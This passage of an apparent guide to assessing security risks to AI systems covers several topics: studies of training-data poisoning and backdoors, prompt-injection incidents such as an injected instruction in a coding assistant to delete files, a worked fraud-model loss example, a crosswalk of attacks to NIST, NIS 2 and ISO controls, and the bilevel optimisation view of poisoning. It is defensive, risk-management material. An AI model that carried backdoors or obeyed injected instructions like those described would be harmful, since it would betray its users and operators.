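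Organisations that struggle to fill in the last column can start from an existing list of motives. Chang, Saade and colleagues (2025) list 19 attacker objectives in *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* and suggest narrowing them down according to the organisation's priorities, risk appetite, sector, legal obligations and system architecture. Cisco sells security products, so the list is likely to include too many motives, but crossing out irrelevant ones is easier than thinking of missing ones.

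The next step is to work out the attack paths open to the people listed in the table. *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?* (Nagaraja and Bahsi, 2026) does this for a hospital assistant built on a language model. It works backwards from a harm, such as a leak of patient records. Each path has a precondition, which gives the attacker a foothold, followed by an execution step, which is the attack itself. In the paper's simplest example, the attacker gains control of what reaches the model, either as a malicious user or by intercepting traffic, and then injects a prompt.

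For the mobile-money operator, the harm is that the model blocks less fraud. The precondition is control over some labels, which a criminal could get by bribing an investigator or stealing an investigator's password. The execution step is marking enough fraudulent transactions as genuine before the next retraining. Both routes to the labels go through the screen where investigators enter their decisions, so one control there would affect both. Nagaraja and Bahsi found a similar pattern in their hospital model, where conventional attacks, attacks on the model and prompt injections converged on a few paths with shared weak points.

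Nagaraja and Bahsi then score how easy each attack path is with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which security teams already use to rate software flaws. The score depends on where the attacker has to be, how complex the attack is, what privileges it needs and whether a user has to act. Where no published flaw resembles an attack on a language model, they state their own assumptions. The method is useful for comparing paths before a system is finished, but it doesn't estimate the probability of an attack, because even a very easy attack may have no one who wants to carry it out.

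### What an attack costs the attacker

The cost of an attack limits who can attempt it. Researchers used to assume that an attacker had to control a certain percentage of the training data, which would make large models harder to poison than small ones. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. The team, which included researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, trained language models from scratch at four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data and trained each configuration three times, for 72 models in all. The fairly harmless backdoor made the model produce gibberish after a trigger and write normally otherwise.

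The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents were 0.00016% of the largest model's training data. Souly and colleagues saw the same pattern in fine-tuning, using a backdoor that made a model comply with harmful requests. When they increased the clean examples for one model from 1,000 to 100,000, the attack's success rate hardly changed.

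An assessor should therefore not rate poisoning as unlikely just because the dataset is large. However, Souly and colleagues found the figure of 250 for simple backdoors, and did not test whether a backdoor from the first stage of training survives the later stages that make a model safe and helpful. Further training on clean data gradually weakened one of their backdoors. The figure also doesn't apply to the mobile-money operator, whose model learns from transfers rather than documents. The operator can still count poisoned examples instead of percentages, but it would have to run its own tests to find how many an attack needs.

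AHRQ PSNet's *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025) summarises a *Nature Medicine* study in which Alber, Yang and colleagues simulated an attack on the Pile, a popular training dataset. They inserted false medical text written by AI, which is more dangerous than gibberish. According to NYU Langone, where Eric Oermann's team did the research, corrupting 0.001% of the data significantly raised the risk of medical harm. One of the team's examples of misinformation was a fabricated study on the safety of opening a patient's skull without anaesthesia.

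That percentage is about six times the one in Souly's largest model, but the two are not really comparable, because the medical attack aimed to change answers to ordinary questions and needed no trigger. The more useful finding for a risk assessment may be that the most popular public benchmarks failed to detect the poisoned models. A hospital that relies on such benchmarks could use a poisoned model for a long time, so its estimate of harm should allow for late discovery.

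An attacker also has to get the material into training data, and by 2023 this was already cheap. Publishers of large image datasets often distribute a list of web addresses instead of the images. Some of the listed domains had expired, so anyone who bought them could change what later users downloaded. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) studied ten of these datasets and calculated that controlling at least 0.01% of each would cost under $60 a year. The researchers bought some of the domains, served no images from them, and counted more than 800 downloads in six months that an attacker could have poisoned.

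In a separate simulation on their own machines, Carlini and colleagues poisoned 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of one dataset, and the resulting model misclassified a chosen image 60% of the time. The prices are now out of date. The researchers warned the maintainers of all ten datasets, and the maintainers of six added integrity checks. An organisation that still trains on an old list of links should find out whether its dataset has these checks.

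Systems that look up documents before answering may be easier to attack, since the attacker does not have to wait for anyone to retrain the model. The survey *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) cites an attack that succeeded more than 90% of the time with five malicious documents for each targeted question. The attacker must still get those documents into the collection, which is simple if the system reads public web pages and much harder if it reads a folder that only three employees can edit.

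All these figures leave out the attacker's time, skill and risk of arrest. They are low enough that expense is not a good reason to rate an attack as unlikely, but they do not show how many people want to attack a given model.

### How often attackers do it

Carlini and colleagues also looked for evidence that someone had already exploited the expired domains. Although the attack had been possible for years, they found no malicious case in the two datasets they searched. The one domain that fitted the pattern belonged to a speculator who used it to show advertisements. An attack can evidently be cheap and possible for years without any known victims.

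Two of the better-known incidents of 2025 involved prompt injection. In June, Microsoft disclosed a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, named EchoLeak by researchers, that allowed a single email to make the assistant leak internal data. Microsoft fixed it and said that no customers had been affected. In July, an outsider inserted a prompt into a release of Amazon's coding assistant, Q Developer, telling it to delete users' files and cloud resources. Amazon said that a syntax error had stopped the code from running. Both incidents are good reasons to put prompt injection in a risk register, but neither provides a loss figure.

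Vassilev and colleagues write that attacks on machine learning have worked under real-world conditions and are growing in sophistication and impact. This does not establish how common they are. In healthcare, the evidence is uneven. *A Decade of Healthcare Cyber Threats* (2026) reports that the US health department recorded 1,710 security incidents in the year to October 2024, up 24% on the year before. But threat models for clinical AI still rest mainly on laboratory demonstrations.

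Even with a longer list of incidents, an assessor could not calculate a frequency without knowing how many models were exposed to the attack, which nobody counts. Many attacks probably go unnoticed, since a model with a backdoor passes routine tests and a company may blame a fall in accuracy on changes in its customers' behaviour. Companies that do notice have little reason to tell the public. Researchers and security vendors, however, publicise their discoveries, so a technique can become well known even if criminals rarely use it. The number of known incidents and the number of research papers are therefore both weak evidence of how common an attack is.

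Splitting the attack into two parts, gaining access and what the attacker does next, can narrow the estimate. *A Decade of Healthcare Cyber Threats* argues that attackers reach clinical AI through the same techniques they already use against hospitals. If that holds in other sectors, ordinary security records can inform the estimate for the first part, even if there are no data on the second.

Suppose the mobile-money operator's records suggest a 30% chance each year that someone steals an investigator's account, and a 20% chance that fraudsters bribe an investigator. The operator then has to guess how often such criminals would go on to poison the labels. If the answer is 10% for both routes, and the routes are independent, the annual probability of poisoning is:

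1 − (1 − 0.30 × 0.10) × (1 − 0.20 × 0.10) = 4.9%, or about 5%

If the answer is 40%, the result is 19%, or about 20%. The operator has some evidence for the chances of theft and bribery, but the whole difference between 5% and 20% comes from a guess about what criminals would do next. Many might prefer to use a stolen account to take money directly.

### The mobile-money example in figures

The average fraudulent transfer is worth $40, so fraudsters attempt to take $160,000 a month. The model normally blocks 80% of this. Suppose poisoning reduces the share to 60%, and the operator needs six weeks to notice the problem and restore an older model. Counting six weeks as a month and a half, the added loss is:

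- Normal monthly loss: $160,000 × 20% = $32,000
- Monthly loss with the poisoned model: $160,000 × 40% = $64,000
- Added loss over six weeks: $32,000 × 1.5 = $48,000

The expected annual loss is the loss multiplied by the annual probability, which is $2,400 at 5% and $9,600 at 20%. The table compares these figures with those for three other invented risks in the operator's register.

| Risk | Loss if it happens | Annual probability | Expected annual loss |
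|---|---|---|---|
| **Poisoning, high estimate** | $48,000 | 20% | $9,600 |
| One-day outage of the payment platform | $60,000 | 10% | $6,000 |
| Theft of money through a staff account | $15,000 | 30% | $4,500 |
| Flood in the server room | $150,000 | 2% | $3,000 |
| **Poisoning, low estimate** | $48,000 | 5% | $2,400 |

Because the ranking depends on a guess, two competent assessors could start from the same facts about the model, and one could rank poisoning as the operator's greatest risk while the other ranks it as the smallest.

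When assessors disagree about the probability of poisoning, the operator can calculate where the ranking changes. Poisoning ranks above the outage when its probability exceeds $6,000 ÷ $48,000, or 12.5%, and below the flood when its probability is under 6.25%. Assessors who estimate 14% and 25% do not need to agree, because poisoning comes first either way. If their estimates fall on both sides of 12.5%, whether the probability exceeds that threshold deserves more work. The operator can record the range and the reasons for it in the register, and revise the range if, for example, another operator reports tampering with labels.

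The $48,000 figure is also uncertain. If the operator took six months to notice, the added loss would be $192,000, and even a 5% probability would give an expected loss of $9,600 a year. Fraudsters might also try more often if they learned that the model had weakened, and doubling their attempts during the six weeks would raise the added loss to $144,000. The operator can at least investigate the delay, for example by checking how long past rises in fraud took to show up in complaints. Spending an afternoon on those records will probably improve the estimate more than further discussion of attackers' motives.

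The expected loss of $2,400 a year is an average. In most years the operator would lose nothing, and in a year with an attack it would lose $48,000. If the probability stays at 5% a year, the chance of at least one attack in ten years is 40%; at 20% a year it is 89%. An operator with $30,000 in reserve has to consider whether it could survive a $48,000 loss, even if the average looks small.

### Harms that money does not capture

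The added loss of $48,000 comes from 1,200 more successful frauds at $40 each. If the operator refunds its customers, the loss appears in its accounts. Otherwise the customers bear it, and the operator could accurately record almost no financial cost. For a customer who earns $100 a month, $40 is 40% of a month's income.

Poisoning could also make the model block more genuine transfers. The operator would lose only a small fee on each one, but a customer might be unable to pay for medicine that day. If most of the false alarms were in one region, people there might switch from mobile money back to cash. A hospital could include compensation for patients harmed by a poisoned model's bad advice when it calculates expected loss, but compensation is a poor measure of an injury or a death.

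Financial figures are still useful to a board. In October, NIST's *Revision Now Available for Public Comment* (2026) introduced draft guidance that promotes describing technology risks in financial, mission and reputational terms, so that executives can compare them with other risks. But those terms describe harm mainly from the organisation's point of view, so the 1,200 customers might count for little unless enough of them complained to damage the operator's reputation.

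The AI RMF's definition of harm includes these customers, as does NIS 2's reference to societal impact. Under ISO/IEC 27001, whether harm to customers counts depends more on the organisation's own criteria, so those criteria should include it. A simple way to do this is to rate harm to people on a separate scale and let a high rating on either scale move a risk to the top of the list. For example, the operator might treat any risk that could lead to fraud against more than 1,000 customers, regardless of its expected annual loss. It would then need to treat poisoning whether the estimated likelihood was 5% or 20%.

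## Matching each attack to framework requirements

Once an organisation has decided which attacks to treat, it needs to know which ones its existing obligations already cover. A crosswalk is a table that links each attack to the requirements that should stop it. It can show where an existing control is enough, so the organisation doesn't write a new one, and where no framework requires the control that is needed. A careless crosswalk can do harm, because people stop looking for gaps in the defences against an attack once the table marks it as covered.

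### From an attack to a requirement

Searching the frameworks for matching words is the easiest way to fill in a crosswalk, but it often gives the wrong answer. Suppose the mobile-money operator's security team needs a control for data poisoning. Poisoning corrupts data, and control 8.13 in Annex A of ISO/IEC 27001 requires data backups, which the operator already makes every night, so the team enters 8.13. Backups may help the operator recover later, but they do not stop anyone from changing a label, and last night's copy also contains the false labels.

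It is safer to work through four steps:

1. Describe the attack. A criminal bribes an investigator to mark fraudulent transfers as genuine.
2. Name the step it exploits. The investigator's decision goes into the training data without anyone else seeing it.
3. State the outcome that would stop it. Nobody can change a label without a second person's approval.
4. Find the requirement that demands this outcome. Control 5.3 in Annex A requires the organisation to separate conflicting duties, such as setting a label and approving it.

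The third step needs the most care. The claim "the training data is secure" is too vague to test, but anyone with access to the label records can check whether two people approved each change.

The outcome also depends on the attacker's route. A second approver would not stop a fraudster who takes out small loans and repays them for 90 days, because the label "genuine" is correct when the lender assigns it. The lender would need to limit how much a group of similar new accounts can influence the next version of the model. Poisoning therefore has two rows in the tables below. Extraction also has two, because an attacker can obtain a copy of the model by querying it, which is what NIST means by the term, or by stealing its weights.

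| Attack | Step it exploits | Outcome that would stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoning by staff | One person's decision becomes a training label | Every change to a label needs a second person's approval |
| Poisoning through public data | The pipeline treats the attacker's examples like any others | Checks remove suspicious examples, or limit their influence, before training |
| Backdoored base model | The organisation builds on a model without knowing how its publisher trained it | The organisation uses only models whose origin it has verified and which it has tested for hidden behaviour |
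| Evasion | The model gives the wrong output for an altered input | Alterations rarely change the decision, or a second check catches those that do |
| Indirect prompt injection | The model follows instructions in a document and acts on them | Text from outside cannot cause a harmful action, whatever the model outputs |
| Extraction through queries | The attacker collects a large number of answers | No user can collect enough answers to build a useful copy |
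| Theft of the weights | The attacker reads the model file | Only a few named accounts can read the file |

### The crosswalk

Each match then needs a mark for its quality:

- Direct: the requirement demands the outcome, so an organisation that ignored the attack would fail to meet it.
- Partial: the requirement demands only some of the outcome, or demands it only if the organisation reads the wording generously.
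- Nominal: the subject sounds right, but the organisation could meet the requirement in full and leave the attack just as easy.

The next table lists the matches a security team is likely to propose. Its letters refer to the ten measures in Article 21(2) of NIS 2.

| Attack | AI RMF | NIS 2 | ISO/IEC 27001, Annex A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoning by staff | Measure 2.7, security evaluation. Partial: it does not call for a second approver. | (i), access control. Partial: it hinders thieves of accounts but not an investigator who is entitled to set labels. | 5.3, segregation of duties. Direct: one person should not both set and approve a label. |
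| Poisoning through public data | Measure 2.7. Partial: an evaluation can reveal the weakness, but nobody has to screen the data. | (e), secure development and maintenance. Partial: the organisation has to count retraining as maintenance. | 8.7, malware protection. Nominal: a false label contains no malicious code. 8.32, change management. Partial: a reviewer can hold back a retrained model but may check only its accuracy. |
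| Backdoored base model | Manage 3.2, monitoring of pre-trained models. Partial: the model behaves normally until the trigger appears. | (d), supply chain security. Partial: the publisher of a free model may not count as a supplier. | 5.21, ICT supply chain. Partial: it supports checks on the source, but an honest publisher may not know about the backdoor. |
| Evasion | Measure 2.7. Partial: the evaluation need not lead to a fix. | (e), including vulnerability handling. Partial: a supervisor could treat the model's weakness as a vulnerability. | 8.29, security testing. Partial: the organisation chooses the tests. |
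| Indirect prompt injection | Measure 2.7. Partial: an evaluation shows which injections work but does not limit the assistant's permissions. | (i), access control. Partial: it limits what the assistant can reach, not how the assistant uses it. | 8.3, information access restriction. Partial, for the same reason as (i). |
| Extraction through queries | Measure 2.7. Partial: an evaluation can estimate how many queries a copy needs. | (i), access control. Nominal: the attacker is a customer with a valid account. | 8.12, data leakage prevention. Nominal: the service is supposed to send out these answers. 8.16, monitoring. Partial: somebody has to define unusual querying. |
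| Theft of the weights | Measure 2.7. Partial: an evaluation may find an open model store but does not close it. | (i), access control and asset management. Direct: the weights are an asset like any other. | 8.3, information access restriction. Direct, for the same reason. |

Only three of the 23 matches between attacks and framework requirements are direct, a difference that a crosswalk using only ticks would not show. These three concern a staff member who misuses a legitimate role or a thief who takes a file. No framework has a requirement that directly matches an attack an outsider can carry out through ordinary use of the system.

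Every entry in the AI RMF column is "partial", even though the framework deals with AI. Its main text lists adversarial examples, data poisoning and model theft among common security concerns, so an evaluation under Measure 2.7 that ignored them would be hard to defend. But Measure 2.7 sets no pass mark, and Manage 1.3, which calls for a response to high-priority risks, allows accepting the risk as a response. The lender could find that half of altered applications get past its fraud model, record this, accept the risk and still be following the framework.

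Where a match is marked direct, the organisation should check that its existing control covers the model's assets, since a rule on access to "customer systems" may not extend to the data scientists' cloud account. Where a match is marked partial, it can add the missing requirements. The lender could extend control 8.29 by requiring a test with altered applications before every release and setting a limit on the share that may get through.

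A nominal match is worth crossing out because it hides a gap. The organisation can then look for a better requirement, such as monitoring instead of leakage prevention, or write its own control, which ISO/IEC 27001 allows. Under NIS 2, it can fall back on risk analysis in letter (a) and the general duty to take proportionate measures. An organisation that has recorded extraction as a serious risk needs a good reason not to address it.

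### What a crosswalk leaves out

The marks do not reflect a framework's legal force. Dhiman argues that crosswalks between individual controls are incomplete and sometimes misleading because they imply that the frameworks are interchangeable. He compares the AI RMF with the AI Act and ISO/IEC 42001, and finds that they differ in legal status, in what they govern and in how they define risk, differences that better wording would not remove. The same objection applies to the table above, because failing to meet a requirement marked as a partial match can lead to a fine under NIS 2 but not under the AI RMF.

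An ISO/IEC 27001 match is also weak evidence that a particular system is secure, because auditors only sample the controls. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives a well-known example from conventional software, in which the US company SolarWinds held ISO/IEC 27001 and SOC 2 attestations throughout the time that intruders had compromised its build pipeline.

Organisations can take candidate matches from the *GenAI Security Industry Framework Crosswalk* (2026) by OWASP, a non-profit known for its lists of software vulnerabilities. The crosswalk maps 51 risks of generative AI to controls in 25 frameworks, including ones from NIST and ISO. It covers language models, agents and data security, so it is more useful for prompt injection than for attacks on a fraud detector. Organisations can then apply the four steps and the marks to each match, because a link between a risk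 and a control does not show how much of the risk the control removes. In a separate guide, *General controls*, OWASP does comment on how fully a standard covers a control, which is worth copying.

Software can also suggest candidate controls. *SMSI* (2026) describes earlier work by Sahu and Speretta, who compared the words in an organisation's security documents with those in NIST's control catalogue to find the most relevant families of controls. The comparison helped people choose and tailor controls but could not do it for them. This limit is unsurprising, since matching words can also lead a team to wrongly choose backups as its answer to poisoning.

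### The Cyber AI Profile

NIST is working on two projects that would do some of this matching for everyone. One builds on its Cybersecurity Framework (CSF) 2.0, a voluntary framework that many security teams already use. The CSF sorts the outcomes of a security programme into six functions: Govern, Identify, Protect, Detect, Respond and Recover. A CSF profile picks out the outcomes that matter most in a particular setting.

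Megas, Cuthill and colleagues (2025), in *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)*, published a preliminary draft in December 2025. For each outcome in the CSF, it sets out considerations in three areas:

- Secure: protecting an organisation's own AI systems, along with their data, suppliers and infrastructure.
- Defend: using AI to improve cybersecurity, for example to sort through alerts.
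- Thwart: preparing for attackers who use AI, for example to write convincing phishing emails.

The attacks in the crosswalk fall mainly under Secure. The other two areas cover AI as a tool, and an organisation could do well in both while its own fraud model remained easy to evade. A company that reports "we follow the Cyber AI Profile" should therefore say which area it means.

The Profile is useful mainly because it lets a security team address unfamiliar attacks on AI systems within a framework it already knows. A team that already reviews its programme under Detect each quarter can add monitoring of model inputs to that review, without setting up a separate AI process. Megas and colleagues do not intend the Profile to replace existing frameworks, and they assume the organisation already has a cybersecurity programme.

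NIST has not finished the profile, which it now calls the *Cyber SI Profile*. Public comments closed on 30 January 2026, and the project's page lists its status as "Reviewing Comments". NIST held three online working sessions in April and May to prepare the next version. In August it published *Workshop Summary Report for "Cyber AI Profile" Hybrid Workshop* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2026), which covers a January meeting.

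According to NIST, participants at that workshop asked for guidance that was not too specific, so that it would not date quickly, but also for use cases and more examples involving agents. These requests are hard to combine. General guidance would probably last longer, but it would leave each organisation to do more of the matching itself, which small security teams are least able to do.

### The control overlays

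NIST's other project is more detailed. It develops overlays, which take controls from SP 800-53, NIST's catalogue of security and privacy controls, and adapt them to one kind of system. The catalogue is the basis for security in US federal systems, and other organisations use it too. NIST began the project in 2025 as Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems (COSAiS) and renamed it Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems (COSIS) on 20 October 2026.

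NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases* describes five kinds of work: using generative AI, using predictive AI, using a single agent, using several agents together, and developing AI. The overlays are voluntary, and NIST suggests that organisations use as many or as few of the suggestions as suit them, alongside the AI RMF Playbook.

In January, NIST (2026) issued the most detailed document so far, an annotated outline of the predictive AI overlay. NIST's method is similar to the four steps above. Its staff match the attacks in the Vassilev taxonomy to SP 800-53 controls, identify the controls an organisation should already have, and then tailor the rest to two example systems. One predicts when machinery will need maintenance, using the organisation's own sensor data. The other screens job applicants' CVs, which come from the public.

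Each entry in the outline states whether the control is in NIST's standard baseline, which stage of the model's life it applies to, how to adapt it and which numbered attacks it addresses. The outline gives 11 controls in full and lists nearly 50 more as candidates, including checks on where components come from (SR-04) and whether inputs are valid (SI-10).

The outline assumes that the organisation has rated its AI system as "moderate impact", meaning that a security failure would do serious but not catastrophic harm, and has already put in place the matching baseline from SP 800-53B. That baseline contains nearly 300 controls and enhancements. Assuming it is in place keeps the overlay short, but an enhancement can then appear without the basic control it extends. For instance, SC-07(10) is about preventing data from leaving across a network boundary, so an organisation that has never defined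 its network boundaries would have to do that first. NIST has invited other suggestions and says it will revisit the assumption, which matters most to small organisations.

NIST is behind schedule on its draft overlay. It first aimed to release one early in the 2026 fiscal year, which began in October 2025, but in January it moved the target to the third quarter, which ended in June. NIST's project page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, still listed only the January outline when it was updated on 20 October. NIST planned to complete the series in 2027 if it had the resources. Until then, organisations can use ideas from the outline but should not claim to comply with an overlay.

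### Checking the attack numbers

The attack numbers may be the most useful part of the overlays because, if they are correct, a security team can look up an attack and get a list of controls. Three of the 11 worked examples show how far the January outline can support this.

Least privilege (AC-06) means giving each person and program only the access they need. The outline applies this to training pipelines and other software as well as to people, and suggests giving each pipeline its own identity and access to only particular datasets and model files. NIST links the control to NISTAML.011, model poisoning, and NISTAML.013, data poisoning. Both fit, because an attacker who cannot write to the data or the model cannot poison them directly. Least privilege would not protect the CV-screening system from a dishonest applicant, however, because applicants need no special access to supply data.

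The list for AC-06 (least privilege) is also incomplete. It includes NISTAML.011, model poisoning that makes a system unavailable, but omits NISTAML.026, model poisoning that steers a system's outputs. Least privilege hinders both, but a team that looked up NISTAML.026 would find baseline configurations, vulnerability scanning and the detection of unauthorised commands, but not least privilege.

Part of the problem is that the taxonomy numbers attacks separately for each goal. *Securing AI Systems* (2025) avoids this by classifying attacks by technique. Anyone who uses the numbers should therefore look up every one that applies to an attack. It is also worth checking NIST's corrections first, because the web page for the report by Vassilev and colleagues lists an error on the report page where the index of attacks begins.

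Threat modelling (SA-11(02)) fits best of the three. Under the outline, developers should keep their understanding of threats up to date and track vulnerabilities in the model, the datasets and the tools. Its numbers stand for data poisoning, evasion and supply chain attacks. A threat model should include all of these, but a good one would also include extraction and privacy attacks, so the numbers are better read as examples than as a limit. This control is not in the moderate baseline, so even an organisation that meets NIST's assumption may have to add it.

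The text for real-time monitoring (SI-04(02)) covers more attacks than the one it is tagged with. It calls for automated methods that identify attempts to subvert the model, such as poisoning and evasion, and also mentions attempts to extract information, but the only number attached is NISTAML.031, model extraction. A team that looked up evasion under NISTAML.022 would therefore miss this control, which is meant to detect evasion attempts as they happen. They would find only impact analysis, threat modelling, quality metrics and the reuse of threat information, which are all worth having but do not provide that detection.

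The denial-of-service control SC-05(03) has the same single number, although its text covers corrupted data and altered inputs. It should probably also have NISTAML.014, which covers attacks that exhaust a system's computing power. In its own table of controls, RAND, a US research organisation, more naturally matches continuous monitoring of inputs and outputs to prompt injection, input manipulation, denial of service and the gradual skewing of a model.

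These faults would be easy to fix, and they appear in a discussion draft. NIST presented the entries as illustrations and asked for corrections. For now, a team should read the text of each control instead of filtering by number. The outline also helps little against prompt injection because it covers only predictive AI. NIST plans to cover generative systems in a later volume.

Organisations that work from ISO/IEC 27001 must also translate each SP 800-53 control into an Annex A control. Real-time monitoring corresponds roughly to 8.16, which requires monitoring for anomalous behaviour but does not mention models, poisoning or evasion. If the lender copies only the control number into its Statement of Applicability, it loses the overlay's guidance, so it should copy the substance of that guidance into its own version of 8.16.

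### Attempts to measure the gaps

A crosswalk shows an organisation where its frameworks fall short. *Quantifying Security Vulnerabilities* (2025) tried to measure the gaps in three AI governance documents: the AI RMF, the UK Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) toolkit on AI and data protection, and ALTAI, the EU's self-assessment list for trustworthy AI. It did not examine NIS 2 or ISO/IEC 27001.

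Five researchers read the documents line by line between May 2023 and May 2024. They recorded a "security concern" wherever a recommendation, carried out as written, could weaken security or expose sensitive data. They rated each concern's probability from 1 to 5 and its severity from 1 to 4, and combined the two into a risk level. Four industry experts then reviewed a sample that favoured the more serious concerns, and the researchers dropped any that fewer than three experts accepted.

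The researchers found 136 concerns, 78 of them in the AI RMF, and agreed closely on what counted as a concern. The study's best-known result is its "compliance-security gap", which was 69.23% for the AI RMF. The abstract describes this as the share of identified risks that the framework leaves unaddressed.

The formula calculates the gap by dividing the number of concerns rated high or extremely high by the total number of concerns the researchers found. A document with a single concern, rated high, would have a gap of 100%, while a document with 50 concerns rated high and 50 rated lower would have a gap of 50%. Readers therefore cannot use the percentage to tell how many attacks a framework covers, or which of two frameworks is safer.

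The figures are also inconsistent. The paper gives the AI RMF's gap as 69.23% in its results and 56.41% in its discussion, and neither agrees with its own count of concerns. One of its tables also swaps the counts for the AI RMF and ALTAI. Recalculating the gap from the counts in the text gives these results:

| Document | Published gap | Serious concerns, as counted in the text | Recalculated gap |
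|---|---|---|---|
| AI RMF | 69.23% | 49 of 78 | 63% |
| ALTAI | 75.00% | 17 of 28 | 61% |
| ICO toolkit | 80.00% | 19 of 30 | 63% |

The published figures for the three documents differ considerably, but the recalculated ones are almost the same. The paper lists other limits, including the small panel of experts and the subjective ratings. The researchers also examined each document on its own, whereas in practice an organisation would use the AI RMF alongside other security controls. Several of the paper's real-world examples, such as a fatal accident with an Uber self-driving car, did not involve an attacker.

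The reasons for the concerns are more informative than the percentages. The researchers attributed 32 of the 78 concerns in the AI RMF to processes it does not fully define and 20 to ambiguous wording, such as "acceptable limits" with no indication of what is acceptable. This agrees with the framework's partial matches in the crosswalk. The study therefore gives some support to the view that the AI RMF is too open to serve as a security standard by itself, but the 69% figure is not the share of attacks it misses.

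### Whether general standards are enough

People who agree that the general frameworks have gaps disagree about how to fill them. In a 2023 report on AI and standardisation, ENISA argued that general standards such as ISO/IEC 27001 could cover much of AI security if standards bodies added guidance on how to apply them. It reasoned that AI systems are largely software, so established software security measures should carry over. ENISA also saw limits to this approach, because the standards apply to organisations rather than individual systems and opaque models are harder to check than ordinary programs.

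The Center for Internet Security (CIS), a US non-profit, publishes a prioritised list of security measures for organisations of all sizes. Its *Artificial Intelligence and Large Language Models Companion Guide* similarly finds that many of these apply directly to AI systems, including asset management, access, logging and supplier governance. The existing measures need to be reinterpreted for prompt injection, poisoned document collections and model updates from a provider. NIST's overlays also adapt existing controls to AI, although NIST has asked reviewers whether AI needs controls that SP 800-53 does not contain.

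The opposing argument is that adding guidance to old standards will always leave gaps. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* notes that the drafters of the CSF, ISO/IEC 27001 and two other widely used security frameworks did not have AI systems in mind, either as things to govern or as targets of attack. Chang and colleagues find that even the AI RMF and NIST's taxonomy of attacks together do not cover every threat and have not kept up with new ones. Their paper presents Cisco's own framework, so they have an interest in this conclusion, but the taxonomy had only a small section on agents in 2025, which supports them.

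The crosswalk suggests that ENISA was right about most of the table. The 17 partial matches fall short mainly because their wording is open to interpretation, and a page of guidance could clarify it, for example by stating that "security testing" of a model includes adversarial inputs. Guidance cannot fix the nominal matches, because "malware protection" cannot be read to cover a false label. Those attacks would need new requirements, though perhaps only a few.

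A bank with machine-learning specialists can write its own guidance for extending control 8.29, but a hospital with two IT staff will probably do only what the standard says. The hospital would therefore gain much more from a standard that names the attacks. An auditor who knows little about AI would also find it easier to ask about an explicit requirement than to argue that a general one covers them.

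Several AI-specific standards now exist or are on the way, and they do different jobs.

ISO/IEC 42001, the AI management standard, is the best established. Dhiman counts 38 controls under nine objectives in its Annex A. A certificate typically lasts three years, with an audit each year. One control requires a process for recording where data came from, which matches poisoning better than most of ISO/IEC 27001 does. But the standard covers responsible AI in general, including fairness and effects on society. An organisation can hold the certificate without testing whether anyone can evade its model, unless its own risk assessment called for the test.

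ETSI EN 304 223 is closer to what critics of general standards want. ETSI, a European standards body, announced it in January 2026 as a baseline of security requirements for AI models and systems. Its 13 principles cover a system's life from design to retirement, and it explicitly addresses threats such as data poisoning and indirect prompt injection. The standard is voluntary, and neither NIS 2 nor ISO/IEC 27001 requires it.

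ISO/IEC 27090 will give guidance on security threats to AI systems and belongs to the same family as ISO/IEC 27001, so it should be the closest match to the added guidance that ENISA recommended. OWASP's undated *AI Security Overview* says the organisation contributed 70 pages to the standard and another 70 to prEN 18282, a draft European standard that supports the AI Act. Organisations should check the current status of ISO/IEC 27090 in ISO's catalogue before citing it in a contract or policy. They will not be able to certify against it even when it is final, because it will only be guidance.

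An organisation can act before this dispute is settled. The lender can take a requirement on poisoned data from EN 304 223, enter it in its Statement of Applicability and have its usual auditor check it. This adds an AI-specific requirement to its work under a general standard and leaves one fewer nominal match in its crosswalk.

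## Protecting training data and acquired models from poisoning

No single measure stops every poisoning attack, so an organisation usually needs several. Describing poisoning mathematically helps the organisation choose them, because it separates what the attacker controls from what the defender controls.

### Poisoning as a two-level optimisation problem

A data poisoner does not set the model's parameters. The attacker supplies or alters some training examples, the victim's algorithm sets the parameters, and the attack works only if the resulting model fails in a useful way. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (2022), a survey of poisoning research, expresses this as one optimisation problem inside another. In slightly simplified notation:

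- Outer problem (the attacker's): choose δ from Δ to maximise E(V, θ*)
- Inner problem (the victim's): θ* is the θ that minimises T(D ∪ Dₚ(δ), θ)

D is the clean training data, and Dₚ(δ) is the attacker's examples after the changes δ. Δ is the set of changes the attacker can make. θ is the model's parameters, and θ* is their values after training. T is the error on the training data, and E is the error on V, a separate set of clean examples.

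The victim trains the model that best fits all the data, including the poisoned part. The attacker looks for the poison that makes this model perform as badly as possible on clean examples.

That version describes an attacker who wants to ruin the whole model. In a targeted attack, the outer problem becomes:

- Choose δ from Δ to minimise E(V, θ*) + E(Vₜ, θ*)

Vₜ contains the inputs the attacker cares about, paired with the answers the attacker wants. For the mobile-money operator, it might contain a fraud ring's typical transfers labelled "genuine". The first term keeps the model accurate on everything else, so a routine accuracy test does not reveal a good targeted attack.

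The problem is hard to solve exactly, because every change to the poison changes the model that training produces. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025) describes the usual procedure as a loop in which the attacker trains a model, adjusts the poison and trains again. This takes a lot of computation for large models. Attackers can instead practise on a smaller substitute model, or use a fixed trigger that needs no optimisation but is easier to detect. A criminal can also bribe an investigator to change labels, which requires no mathematics.

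Each defence acts on a different part of the problem. Choosing sources carefully and limiting access reduce Dₚ and Δ, filtering removes Dₚ before training, and robust training changes the inner problem. Scanning and retraining act on θ*, after the damage may already have happened.

### Choosing sources and recording provenance

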